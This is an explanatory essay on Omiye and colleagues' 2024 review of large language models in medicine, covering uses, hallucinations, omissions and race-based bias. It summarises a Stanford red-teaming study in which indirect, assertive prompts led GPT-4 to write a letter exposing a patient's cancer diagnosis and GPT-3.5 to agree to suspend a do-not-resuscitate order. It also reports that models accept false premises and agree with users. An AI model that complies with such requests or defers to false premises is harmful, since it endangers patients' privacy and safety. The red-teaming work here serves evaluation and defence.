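# "Large Language Models in Medicine: The Potentials and Pitfalls", the 2024 review by Omiye and colleagues

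## What the review says language models are and can do in medicine

*Large Language Models in Medicine: The Potentials and Pitfalls* is a review article that introduces clinicians to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a large amount of text to predict the next piece of text, and then adapt to answer questions and follow instructions. Jesutofunmi Omiye, Haiwen Gui, Shawheen Rezaei, James Zou and Roxana Daneshjou, from Stanford University's departments of dermatology and biomedical data science, wrote the article. They posted a preprint on 31 August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT came out (Omiye, Gui and colleagues, 2023), and published the finished version in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, online on 30 January 2024 and in print that February (Omiye, Gui and colleagues, 2024).

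The article is for doctors and other health professionals with no background in machine learning, and it comes with a short hands-on tutorial. The preprint describes attention, a part of the network, as helping models "comprehend context and learn meaning". The journal version adds a warning that "the models do not 'understand' the actual content". The American College of Physicians' newsletter, I.M. Matters, quoted this warning in *Review finds potential uses, pitfalls for generative AI in medicine* (2024).

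This is a narrative review, so Omiye and colleagues chose the studies by judgement, without a systematic search protocol. Such a review can explain a field to newcomers and show that a model has done something at least once, but it can't show how often, because readers don't know what was left out. Here, that was a lot. Omiye and colleagues mention that a brief PubMed search for "ChatGPT" returned more than 800 results, and their survey of medical uses cites about twenty works.

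### How a model is made

Training starts with splitting text into tokens, which can be as small as a character or as large as a word. In Omiye and colleagues' example, "hypertension" might be split into "hy", "per" and "tension". Each token then becomes a list of numbers, since a neural network can only do arithmetic.

The network in these models is a transformer, and its central mechanism is attention. For each token, attention computes a weight for the other tokens in the input (only the earlier ones in GPT-type models) and mixes in information from them in proportion to those weights. For example, if the numbers for "pain" in "the patient denies chest pain" don't take in enough information from "denies", the model will treat the sentence as meaning the opposite. Omiye and colleagues compare attention to a physician picking out the important details of a case and ignoring the rest.

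The next stage, pre-training, is long and expensive. Developers feed the network unlabelled text, such as web pages, Wikipedia, computer code, social media posts and books, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. That is about 0.01 when p is 0.99, and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers it learns, to reduce the penalty slightly, then repeats this with more text many times. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the token that comes next. GPT-3, the model family from which ChatGPT was developed, reportedly has about 175 billion parameters. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but is not yet much use for anything else. The model learned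 whatever medical knowledge it has because that knowledge helped it predict the next token.

Fine-tuning makes the base model usable. Developers train it further on narrower material, which for a medical application could be transcripts of consultations. They also have people compare several answers to the same question, train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to give answers that score well. Fine-tuning takes less computing than pre-training but far more human labour.

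Omiye and colleagues add that developers can supplement fine-tuning with Constitutional AI, which they describe in the preprint as embedding rules "directly into the model's architecture". This is wrong, because the method doesn't change the architecture, meaning the layers and how they connect. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who introduced the method, had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a set of principles written in plain English. They trained the model on the rewrites, then used a model's judgments instead of people's to decide which of two answers was less harmful. The principles affect the parameters only through training examples, so the finished model can still break them, which a clinician who pictured built-in rules would not expect.

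The last step is prompting, in which the user gives the model text (a prompt) without changing the model itself. The prompt can include a few worked examples of the task (few-shot prompting) or none (zero-shot prompting). It can also ask the model to write out its reasoning step by step (chain-of-thought prompting).

In the preprint, Omiye and colleagues also incorrectly describe self-consistency prompting as challenging the model to verify the consistency of its responses. The model doesn't verify anything in this method, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google developed. Researchers sample many separate chains of reasoning for one question and keep the most common final answer. If seven out of ten chains arrive at a dose of 40 mg, the answer is 40 mg. This filters out random errors, but not errors the model makes every time.

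The other technique is prompt tuning, developed by Brian Lester and colleagues, also at Google. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged and learns a short series of lists of numbers, which are placed before the user's text to steer the model towards a task. This takes little computation and lets one model serve many tasks, with a different learned prefix for each. The preprint correctly presents prompt tuning as efficient but wrongly describes it as a way "to update the model's parameters". Google's researchers adapted the technique for their medical model Med-PaLM, which is why a review for doctors covers it.

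### Four groups of uses

The review centres on a table that sorts possible uses into four groups and gives each a pitfall and a remedy. The journal version kept the same four groups, judging by Medical Xpress' *Review reveals potential uses and pitfalls for generative AI in the medical* (2024). The preprint's version is condensed below.

| Group | Tasks | Pitfall | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | Insurance authorisation letters, summaries of notes, help with records, messages to patients | No publicly available model complied with HIPAA, the US health privacy law | Build models into electronic health record systems |
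| Adding to clinicians' knowledge | Questions about diagnosis and management, writing and translating patient education material | Bias carried over from pre-training data | Specialised models trained on carefully curated data, and always a human in the loop |
| Education | Recommendation letters, exam questions and practice cases, summaries at student level | Repetitive, unoriginal output | Teach users how the technology works, and to augment their work with it rather than replace it |
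| Research | Ideas, papers, grant applications | The ethics of machine-written publications, and unequal access | Discussion about widening access |

Some of the pairings are loose. The research row lists the ethics of having ChatGPT write papers as a concern, but the only remedy listed is for unequal access. More surprisingly, the row on diagnosis and management lists bias as the pitfall but omits simple error, which Omiye and colleagues discuss elsewhere in the text.

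The tutorial gives each group an exercise. For administration, Omiye and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a letter to the insurer Aetna requesting authorisation for a total left hip replacement in a patient with osteoarthritis. The letter had placeholders for identifying details, which the authors liked because they tell readers never to enter such details. For education, they asked GPT-4, then available only to paying subscribers, for a question on the side effects of digoxin, a heart drug, in the style of Step 3 of the US medical licensing examination. They found the result clear, but note that real Step 3 questions can be vaguer and that readers who repeat the exercise will probably see the model make some things up when it explains its answer.

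The research exercise was to outline a review paper on social media in healthcare. The first outline was comprehensive but generic, and a second prompt, asking for a literature review in the introduction, made it more specific. The remaining exercise, a patient handout on acid reflux, went wrong in a way that illustrates the review's warnings about invented information. These exercises work well for teaching, but they are weak evidence because each produced only one or two outputs, and only the authors judged them.

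The studies behind the table were slightly stronger than that. Most were small, early tests of ChatGPT from 2023. Researchers asked it common patient questions about hip replacement, snake bites and preventing heart disease, and compared its suggestions with the decisions of a breast cancer tumour board. Others had it draft discharge summaries and operative notes, or answer licensing-exam questions. These tests show that a model could produce an acceptable answer under test conditions, but not how its use would affect patients or a doctor's working day. Omiye and colleagues acknowledge this and call for "rigorous real world evaluation" before any clinical use of the documentation tools.

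### The same uses in late 2026

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* questioned 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Over 80% reported using AI professionally, double the share in 2023. The most common uses were documentation and summarising. Nearly 40% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 26 percentage points more than in 2024. These figures are self-reported, and "AI" includes more than language models.

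Hospitals have also begun to use language models for administrative work, as the review proposes. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes a European university hospital that installed a language model within its own record system and network. After a month's pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened it to everyone, and 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it over five months, mainly to find information and get help with documentation. These figures show demand but don't measure the quality of the documents, which researchers have studied most closely in discharge summaries.

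A discharge summary tells a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what needs doing next. A team at Imperial College London had GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model from 2024, draft these summaries from the records of five London hospitals. According to the university's page, *Could AI improve discharge summaries*, 12 doctors graded summaries of 1,294 real hospital stays, half written by the AI and half the original ones, without knowing which was which. The doctors would have signed off 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, against 70% of the human ones. Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues published this comparison in JAMA Network Open in 2026 as *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries*. The university's page lists the journal as JMIR AI, which instead published the team's earlier development study of just 52 stays, *Real-World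 Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*.

The graders also scored each summary for the harm that missing or wrong information might do. According to Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, 26.2% of the AI clinical summaries scored 3 or higher, compared with 45.1% of the doctors'. For the section on plans and requested actions, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%. The AI drafts did better, but about a quarter of them still worried the graders. The doctors' figures are more surprising, since these were the hospitals' own summaries. The study was retrospective and covered admissions from 2022 and 2023, with a median stay of three days. It did not test how a tired doctor would use a fluent draft at the end of a shift, or how the model would handle a patient who had spent six weeks in intensive care.

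*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reported a less favorable result for AI at a Dutch hospital. Eight blinded clinicians graded 292 pairs of summaries, each pair covering the same stay. Total scores were level, but the AI versions were more concise and less complete. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the AI versions, compared with 95.5% of the physicians' versions. The physicians' summaries were strong, with a median completeness score of 5 out of 5, and whether AI outperforms doctors at this task seems to depend a good deal on how well those doctors write summaries.

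Tests in real clinical use are still small. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which 11 hospital physicians used a system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write summaries of patients' hospital stays. The researchers found low potential for harm, less burnout and modest time savings.

There is now a very large study of the second group of uses, adding to clinicians' knowledge. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues, in work led from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, analysed questions to OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinicians, and published the results in JAMA on 15 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), 952,008 verified US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026,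 or about 285 each. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265.

The researchers used a language model to sort the questions by purpose. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) reports that 51.9% of the questions concerned clinical decisions and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Treatment accounted for 33.1% of physicians' questions. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a commentary in French for Swiss doctors, concludes that the reliability of these tools for choosing a drug or dose, which makes up most real use, remains largely unknown because most published evaluations test diagnosis and exam questions. The exam results that impressed people in 2023 are little help in judging that reliability.

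Clinicians often asked about fields other than their own. Nonalgorithmic reports that the share of such questions ranged from 35% in the lowest specialty to 88% in emergency medicine. Some of that must come from how questions were classified, since emergency physicians treat diseases from every specialty. But a doctor asking about an unfamiliar field is less able to spot a bad answer. Physicians within ten years of graduation used the platform most relative to their numbers, which makes it part of medical education. The study measured only use, not whether the answers were right or patients did better. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

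Diagnosis is the smaller part of actual use but has the most impressive test results. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 preprint by Microsoft researchers, describes a benchmark built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Earlier tests gave the model an organized summary and often a list of answers to choose from. In this one, the physician or AI system must decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis, while the benchmark adds up the estimated cost. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, coordinates language models as a simulated panel of clinicians. The panel chooses a question or test, uses the result to revise its list of possible diagnoses, and repeats the process.

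The full study came out in *Science* on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO scored 83%, physicians with textbooks and online references 36%, and physicians without them 22%. On a second set of more ordinary emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The second comparison probably matters more. General physicians almost never see journal cases of this kind and would refer them to specialists, but Microsoft compared its system only with individual doctors. The emergency cases are closer to daily work, and the gap is still wide. However, all the patients were simulated. The next step is a test with real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like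 a doctor* (2026).

Microsoft also found that its system's diagnostic work-ups cost less than the physicians' did. But Cheng (2026) reports in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. The two findings may well be compatible. Microsoft's benchmark counts the cost of every test, and the company's researchers tuned one version of the system to save money. A model that is only given a case and asked for a plan has no budget and faces no penalty for adding another scan. The ratio doesn't show whether the extra tests were wasteful or whether some would have caught something the physicians missed.

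## Inaccurate, invented and unstable answers

In the preprint, Omiye and colleagues discuss wrong answers under two headings, one about training data and one titled "Weak input, poor output, and change over time". These sections cover at least seven faults with different causes, so a precaution against one may not help with the others.

### Seven faults

Some errors come from the training text, which is too large for people to check and stops at a cutoff date. If a guideline changes after that date, the model will keep producing the old advice until the developer retrains it, which is expensive. Many medical tools now address this with retrieval, in which the software searches a library and adds what it finds to the prompt. Retrieval works only if the search finds the right document and the model uses it properly.

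If exam questions and their answers are in a model's training text, the model can reproduce the answers from memory, and its score will overstate how well it handles new questions. Omiye and colleagues mention that OpenAI found such overlap after training GPT-3 but couldn't afford to train it again. Exam scores can mislead people choosing a model even without this overlap. The BRIDGE benchmark tested 95 models on 87 tasks from real clinical data in nine languages. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, a 2026 paper on interpreting seizures, reports that even the strongest proprietary models were unreliable on tasks resembling everyday documentation.

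A hallucination is output that presents as fact something false or unsupported by the source text. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary lists no allergies for a patient whose notes record a penicillin allergy. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source neither states nor implies. When there is no source text, as with most questions to a chatbot, the model can also invent facts about the world, such as a journal article that doesn't exist. Models hallucinate because they predict the next token without checking it against the facts, and they can still produce a probable continuation when their training data contained little on the subject.

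Omiye and colleagues say that researchers "prompted LLMs to summarize documents" and found substantial amounts of invented content. In the 2020 paper they cite, Joshua Maynez and colleagues at Google studied earlier systems trained to write one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles, and did not prompt chatbots. Many of the human-written summaries in the training set contained details missing from the articles, so the systems had learned to add some. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination comes from this paper and is still useful. Its error rates are very weak evidence of how accurately GPT-4 summarises a patient's notes.

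A confident tone makes any of these errors harder to catch. If a model gives one drug a probability of 40% and another 35%, the user sees a fluent sentence recommending a drug, with no sign that the two probabilities were close.

Models are also sensitive to wording. Every word of the prompt affects the probabilities of the next token, and each new token affects those that follow, so a small change at the start can lead to a different answer. Models can also accept false premises. If a doctor asks why a drug is the best treatment for a condition it doesn't treat, a list of reasons is often a more probable continuation than a correction. Fine-tuning can make this worse, since people tend to rate agreeable answers more highly. Omiye and colleagues recommend that clinicians learn prompt engineering, the craft of wording requests. This should help with careless wording, but a doctor who believes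 something false has no reason to word the question neutrally.

Finally, developers replace the model behind a product's name, so the version a hospital tested may not be the one it is using a few months later. The review cites a 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who also co-wrote the review. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on some tasks. *AI in respiratory care*, a 2026 test of newer chatbots on 90 questions from guidelines for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, found stable performance over seven days, though that is too short a period to show much about the effect of new versions.

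### The handout with invented sources

The review's tutorial includes an example of hallucination. Omiye and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a one-page patient handout on acid reflux, in language a ten-year-old could follow. The advice appeared accurate, but the sources listed on the handout did not exist.

A model can give correct advice about acid reflux but invent the references for it. Such advice appears all over the web in much the same words, so the most probable text is usually correct. References have a rigid form (surnames, year, title, journal) that a model can easily reproduce, but any particular article may appear in the training data only a few times. The most probable surname, title and journal can therefore come from different articles, or from none. This is a problem for readers, who normally take a list of sources as a reason to trust the text above it.

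Omiye and colleagues suggest running the prompt again and comparing the results. The output will probably differ, because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature (T) controls this randomness. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With three candidate tokens at 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, a temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. As T approaches zero, the software picks the most likely token nearly every time. This makes answers more repeatable but not more accurate. If the most likely reference is invented, the software will keep producing it at a low temperature.

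### Red teaming at Stanford

Four of the review's five authors, all except Zou, later helped to measure these faults in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025). Eighty clinicians, students and engineers took part in a red-teaming event, in which people deliberately try to draw bad answers from a model. The teams wrote 376 prompts of a kind that a clinician might use, and the researchers put each one to four versions of ChatGPT, collecting 1,504 responses. Two medically trained reviewers judged every response, and a third settled disagreements.

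| Model | Inappropriate responses, out of 376 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97 | 25.8% |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 16.5% |
| GPT-4 with internet access | 67 | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 20.4% |

Overall, 20.1% of the responses were inappropriate, and about half of those contained hallucinations or other inaccuracies. The other problems concerned safety, privacy and bias, and some responses had several problems. Since the participants were looking for weak spots, 20.1% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. The standard was also strict, since it counted "unwarranted vagueness" as an inaccuracy.

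Some errors were crude. When asked for the due date of a patient whose last period began on 1 September, GPT-3.5 tried to add 280 days but gave 30 November instead of early June. In another case, a model's summary stated that a patient had never been pregnant, although the original note listed a caesarean section.

Other faulty references were harder to spot than the handout's fake sources, because checking that the articles existed would not have exposed the problem. One participant asked GPT-4 for advice on counselling a patient with painful bone disease, and for three references. All three articles were real and the journals were correct, but none supported the advice, and one was a trial of treatments for depression.

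The event also showed that wording could change the models' answers. When asked directly, the models said it was inappropriate to leave a patient's health information in a public place. But when a participant asked for a letter giving a patient's brain cancer diagnosis, to be left in the lobby of his workplace, GPT-4 wrote it without any warning. Chang and colleagues found that indirect requests in an assertive tone often led to inappropriate answers. GPT-3.5, playing an oncologist, also agreed to suspend a patient's do-not-resuscitate order for the night after a relative threatened to sue.

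The paper's abstract says that 21.5% of the responses that were appropriate with GPT-3.5 were inappropriate in updated models, but the correct figure is 29%. GPT-3.5 answered 279 of the 376 prompts appropriately, and at least one of the three later models failed on 81 of those 279. The abstract's percentage instead divides 81 by all 376 prompts. Some answers also improved. Of the 97 prompts that GPT-3.5 got wrong, at least one later model answered 85 appropriately.

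Some of these changes must be chance, since the researchers collected one response per model and the same model might have answered differently a second time. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 by 15 prompts, which could also be chance. Still, the review's warning holds up. A newer model can be better on average and fail at something the old one did well, so a hospital needs to repeat its own tests after an upgrade.

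*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a 2026 systematic review, lists red teaming among the ways to reduce hallucinations. Red teaming itself only finds them, and someone then has to fix the model or change how people use it.

### Advice that leaves something out

Omiye and colleagues discuss what models invent at length but say almost nothing about what they omit, which may well be the bigger danger. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor at Stanford had written to a specialist for advice. They listed 4,249 possible actions across the cases, such as ordering a urine test or starting a certain antibiotic. Three physicians rated whether each action's benefits outweighed its harms, and how much harm would result from doing it wrongly or failing to do it. The researchers compared each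 model's advice with these ratings.

The worst model made at least one potentially severe error in 22.2% of cases, and the best did so in about 9%. No patient received this advice, so these are potential harms. The researchers used the word "severe" only where all the raters agreed.

Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors. The abstract gives this as a share of "errors" in general, but omissions accounted for only 50.2% of all harmful errors, including mild ones. The benchmark's design also explains some of the 76.6%, because 63.9% of the severe errors were omissions even when Wu and colleagues picked actions at random. The models' share was 12.7 percentage points higher. On the other hand, the menu of actions started from suggestions by eight language models, so an action that none of them suggested may never have counted as missing.

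The review advises having a person check the output, but omissions are harder to catch this way than visible errors. A doctor can look up a suspicious dose or reference on the screen, but to notice a missing test, the doctor has to think of it independently. A doctor who can reliably do that has less need to ask the model in the first place.

A cautious model can also be unsafe, because it may omit recommendations the patient needs. Wu and colleagues tested one prompt that asked models to avoid harm at all costs and normally give no more than five recommendations, and another that asked them to maximise benefit and minimise harm. Switching from the first prompt to the second made GPT-5 safer and Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe. GPT-5 had been making too few recommendations, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was already making plenty. A clinician can't work out from general principles which instruction will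 help. The models' scores on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, are not much of a guide either, since they showed no significant correlation with safety.

Despite these errors, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher on overall safety than ten internal medicine physicians, who worked through some of the cases using the internet and reference works but no AI. The weakest models did far worse than the physicians. A baseline that only reassured every patient would have made a severe error in about 29% of cases. Having other models review and revise the first one's advice improved safety: the best three-model combinations scored 8 points higher than the best single models.

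### Errors in Kenyan clinics

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied advice that clinicians received while treating patients at a chain of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who are not physicians, see most of the patients there. From July to September 2024, staff could press a button in the record system to send a visit's details to GPT-4o and get feedback. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these visits.

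The reviewers found hallucinations in 50 responses, or 3.4%, using a broad definition that included clinically inaccurate statements as well as fabricated ones. In 14 of them, the model had misread a drug name or an abbreviation, such as taking "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", for "female genital circumcision". Eight contradicted the clinician's notes, and another eight misinterpreted a measurement, such as an oxygen saturation of 95%, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude. The reviewers didn't explain the remaining 20 well enough to classify them.

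Potentially harmful advice was more than twice as common, at 115 responses (7.8%), so a hospital that counted only hallucinations would have missed most of the risk. The reviewers considered only 37 of these responses a major concern. Unsuitable medication was the most frequent problem, with 54 cases, followed by failure to mention a critical possible diagnosis, with 37. Omission matters here too, though it doesn't dominate as it does in NOHARM.

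More worryingly, the reviewers judged that clinicians had fully or partly adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations, even though they changed nothing in 62% of all visits. In 118 visits, the tool reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes, and follow-up found no patients harmed by the bad advice. On this evidence, the tool probably did more good than harm, but not by a wide margin. A later randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics found no significant change in short-term patient outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

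### Does training on medical data help?

The review's main technical remedy for inaccuracy is to train models on medical data. In the preprint, Omiye and colleagues say that models pre-trained on medical text outperform general ones on biomedical tasks, "with some exceptions like GPT-4". This was a big exception, because GPT-4 was then the strongest general model. Their evidence that general models do poorly on medical questions is a 2020 paper. They also cite Michael Wornow and colleagues for the advantages of models built from health records, but those researchers were much more sceptical and argued that most tests of such models revealed little about their usefulness to hospitals.

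The general models soon improved. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes Medprompt, which uses few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting on a general model and combines several answers. Without medical fine-tuning, that model matched or beat specially trained models on standard medical benchmarks. *Promises and challenges of applying large language models in the healthcare domain*, a 2026 review, however, still credits specialised models with superior "knowledge fidelity", though its example, Med-PaLM 2, dates from 2023.

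The best-known recent comparison is *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025), by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin. It compared general models with two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The final version, published in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026, used newer general models and added ratings by physicians. The table combines exam and benchmark scores from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* with the physicians' ratings from the journal's *Peer Review File*. HealthBench, the second test, uses physician-written criteria to grade answers to health questions.

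| System | MedQA, % correct | HealthBench, out of 100 | Physicians' rating, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google's AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

The general models outperformed the medical products in all three comparisons, though on MedQA Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500. Physicians judged the two medical products to be about as good as the AI summary at the top of a Google search.

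The journal's reviewers had serious objections to the first version. OpenAI had created HealthBench, an OpenAI model graded the answers, and another OpenAI model came top. MedQA and HealthBench were also public, so the general models might have trained on the questions. The researchers then replaced the single grader with a panel of three models, but these were the same three models they were testing, and one reviewer pointed out that the grading was still circular.

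The researchers' better answer was to collect 100 questions that could not have leaked, because clinicians had put them to NYU Langone's private GPT system. Twelve physicians rated the responses without knowing which system had produced them, and the researchers agreed to treat these ratings as their main evidence. The physicians' agreement on individual scores was poor (0.10 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but their scores were usually within a point of each other, and all twelve ranked the general models above the medical products. A remaining weakness is that the questions came from people already using a general chatbot, who may have brought it the kinds of question it handles well.

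Another objection was that the researchers reached the general models through a programming interface but typed questions into the medical products' websites, where hidden instructions and length limits could affect the answers. The researchers replied that the products offered no such interface. They declined to match the length and format of the answers, because clinicians have to use the answers as the products give them. That is a fair way to compare products, but it makes it harder to tell why one did better.

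A breakdown of errors, requested by a reviewer, supports the concern about omissions. Of 101 notes physicians wrote on low-scoring answers, 55 mentioned incomplete content, 33 a safety-critical omission, 20 a factual error and four a hallucination. OpenEvidence accounted for 12 of the safety-critical omissions, against two to four for each general model, which casts some doubt on the researchers' conclusion that its weakness was "communication, not knowledge". However, the notes were optional, and the researchers devised the categories afterwards. They queried these models in February 2026, and comparable error counts for the models of late 2026 do not seem to have appeared yet.

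OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the company accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that it had refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests and stood by the results. In a later preprint, OpenEvidence beat the general models, but the company helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, a separate blinded study at several centres, raters preferred ChatGPT-5 Thinking, a general model, to both OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, a certified medical device in Europe.

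This evidence only partly tests the review's claim, which was about models that developers had trained on medical text. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are finished products that combine a language model with retrieval, hidden instructions and a house style. Their makers don't disclose how they work, and either could run on a general model that is a generation behind. Retrieval systems can also do well. In NOHARM, the medical retrieval system LiSA 1.0 was among the five best performers, statistically tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The June 2026 study is good evidence that a medical label doesn't guarantee better answers. To find out whether medical training improves a model, researchers would need to train a copy of a current general model further on medical text, then give the original and the copy the same questions.

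## Bias and race-based medicine

Omiye and colleagues define bias in the preprint's glossary as "systematic errors in the output of a model" that result from flawed assumptions in the machine learning process. They say these errors usually come from the training data and that fine-tuning can make them worse. Systematic errors go in the same direction each time, so they don't cancel out over many answers. The review's examples all concern groups who might get worse answers than others, mainly Black patients and people with disabilities.

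The review's main example of bias is race-based medicine, the use of a patient's race as if it were a biological measurement. The standard US formula for kidney function used to give Black patients a higher result than other patients with the same blood test result. The phrase about flawed assumptions doesn't quite fit this example, because a model that repeats the formula has learned its training text correctly, and the mistake was in the medicine the text describes.

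A model that repeats an obsolete race-based formula is biased, but it isn't hallucinating, because the formula is real. It would be hallucinating if it made up a formula, whether or not the formula involved race. The distinction matters when a doctor checks an answer, because a search won't turn up an invented formula but will find the obsolete one in many reputable sources, which the doctor may take as confirmation.

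The review's argument about harm has four premises: training text contains refuted claims about race, models repeat these claims, clinicians may act on them, and patients suffer as a result. Developers of commercial models rarely disclose their training text, so outsiders can't check it directly, but the claims are easy to find. The website of the US government's institute for diabetes and kidney disease (NIDDK) still includes the old kidney formula, with its multiplier for African Americans, under the title *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*. Human readers can tell from the word "previous" that the formula is outdated, but a model may learn the formula without that warning.

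The review also cites *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020), a Google study that predates ChatGPT. The researchers took 4,889 online comments that mentioned mental illness and found that words about homelessness, guns and drugs were more common in them than in other comments. They duplicated toxic comments until these made up half of each sample, which may have exaggerated the link. The review correctly reports the result as a finding about text that people wrote.

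Hutchinson and colleagues also tested models, none of them chatbots. When BERT, an early language model, filled in the missing word in sentences about different people, it produced negative words more often for most of the disability phrases. A classifier for detecting abusive comments gave "I am a tall person" a toxicity score of 0.03 and "I am a deaf person" a score of 0.44. The review attributes the negative associations to "LLMs", which is fair if BERT counts as one, but a doctor reading that would probably think of ChatGPT.

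### Nine questions about race

The review's evidence that chatbots repeat racial claims comes mainly from its own authors. The preprint says "multiple groups" have shown that models promote race-based medicine, but the study it cites on kidney function, *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), is by Omiye, Lester, Daneshjou and two others. That study tested ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude between May and August 2023.

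Four physicians wrote nine questions, drawing on discredited race-based formulas and on a 2016 study of false beliefs among medical students and residents. The researchers put each question to each model five times, clearing the conversation after each run, for a total of 45 answers per model. Two physicians judged whether each answer contained debunked racial content, and a third settled the one case in which they disagreed.

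| Topic | What the models answered |
|---|---|
| Kidney function | All four models had failures. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended using race and justified it with a false claim about muscle mass. |
| Lung capacity | All four had failures when the question mentioned a Black man or woman, and none when it left race out. |
| Skin thickness | All four described differences between Black and white skin that don't exist. |
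| Pain threshold | GPT-4 was correct in every run. Some of Claude's answers gave biological differences. Bard reported no difference in threshold but made unsupported claims about Black patients' cultural beliefs. |
| Brain size | All four correctly answered that there is no difference. |
| Genetic basis of race | Almost all the answers were appropriate. Claude called race a social construct, then suggested a biological explanation. |

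The models did best on the claim about brain size, the most notorious one. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human feedback during fine-tuning may have corrected answers on sensitive subjects where misinformation is well known. They couldn't confirm this because the companies don't disclose enough about training, but it is plausible, since a person rating answers would notice a racist remark about brains more readily than an outdated term in an equation.

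Leaving race out of the question produced an acceptable answer about lungs but not about kidneys, so it isn't a reliable precaution. Some faults appeared in only a few of the five runs, so asking each question once could have missed them. The models also made up equations for both kidney function and lung capacity, but the researchers didn't count these hallucinations systematically.

The researchers acknowledge that five runs per question is few and that different wording might change the results. They treated any harmful answer as notable, as is standard in red teaming, the method used in the larger Stanford study published in 2025. The results therefore show that all four models could produce race-based medicine, but not how often doctors would have encountered it. The researchers also asked the models for facts and formulas, not to treat a patient.

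A year later, Google researchers put the same nine questions to the company's medical models, Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, 2024) report that Med-PaLM 2 gave appropriate answers on lung capacity, brain size and the genetic basis of race. It still repeated the myth about skin thickness, recommended kidney calculators that include race, and misstated numbers in them.

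The raters' performance was more worrying. Only one of the five physicians and one of the five health equity experts flagged the false claim about skin. Most raters also saw no bias in the recommendation of the old kidney calculators. Pfohl and colleagues concluded that their procedure might be less sensitive than they wanted. Even raters looking for bias can miss an obsolete medical claim if they don't know it is obsolete.

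### What the kidney formula did to patients

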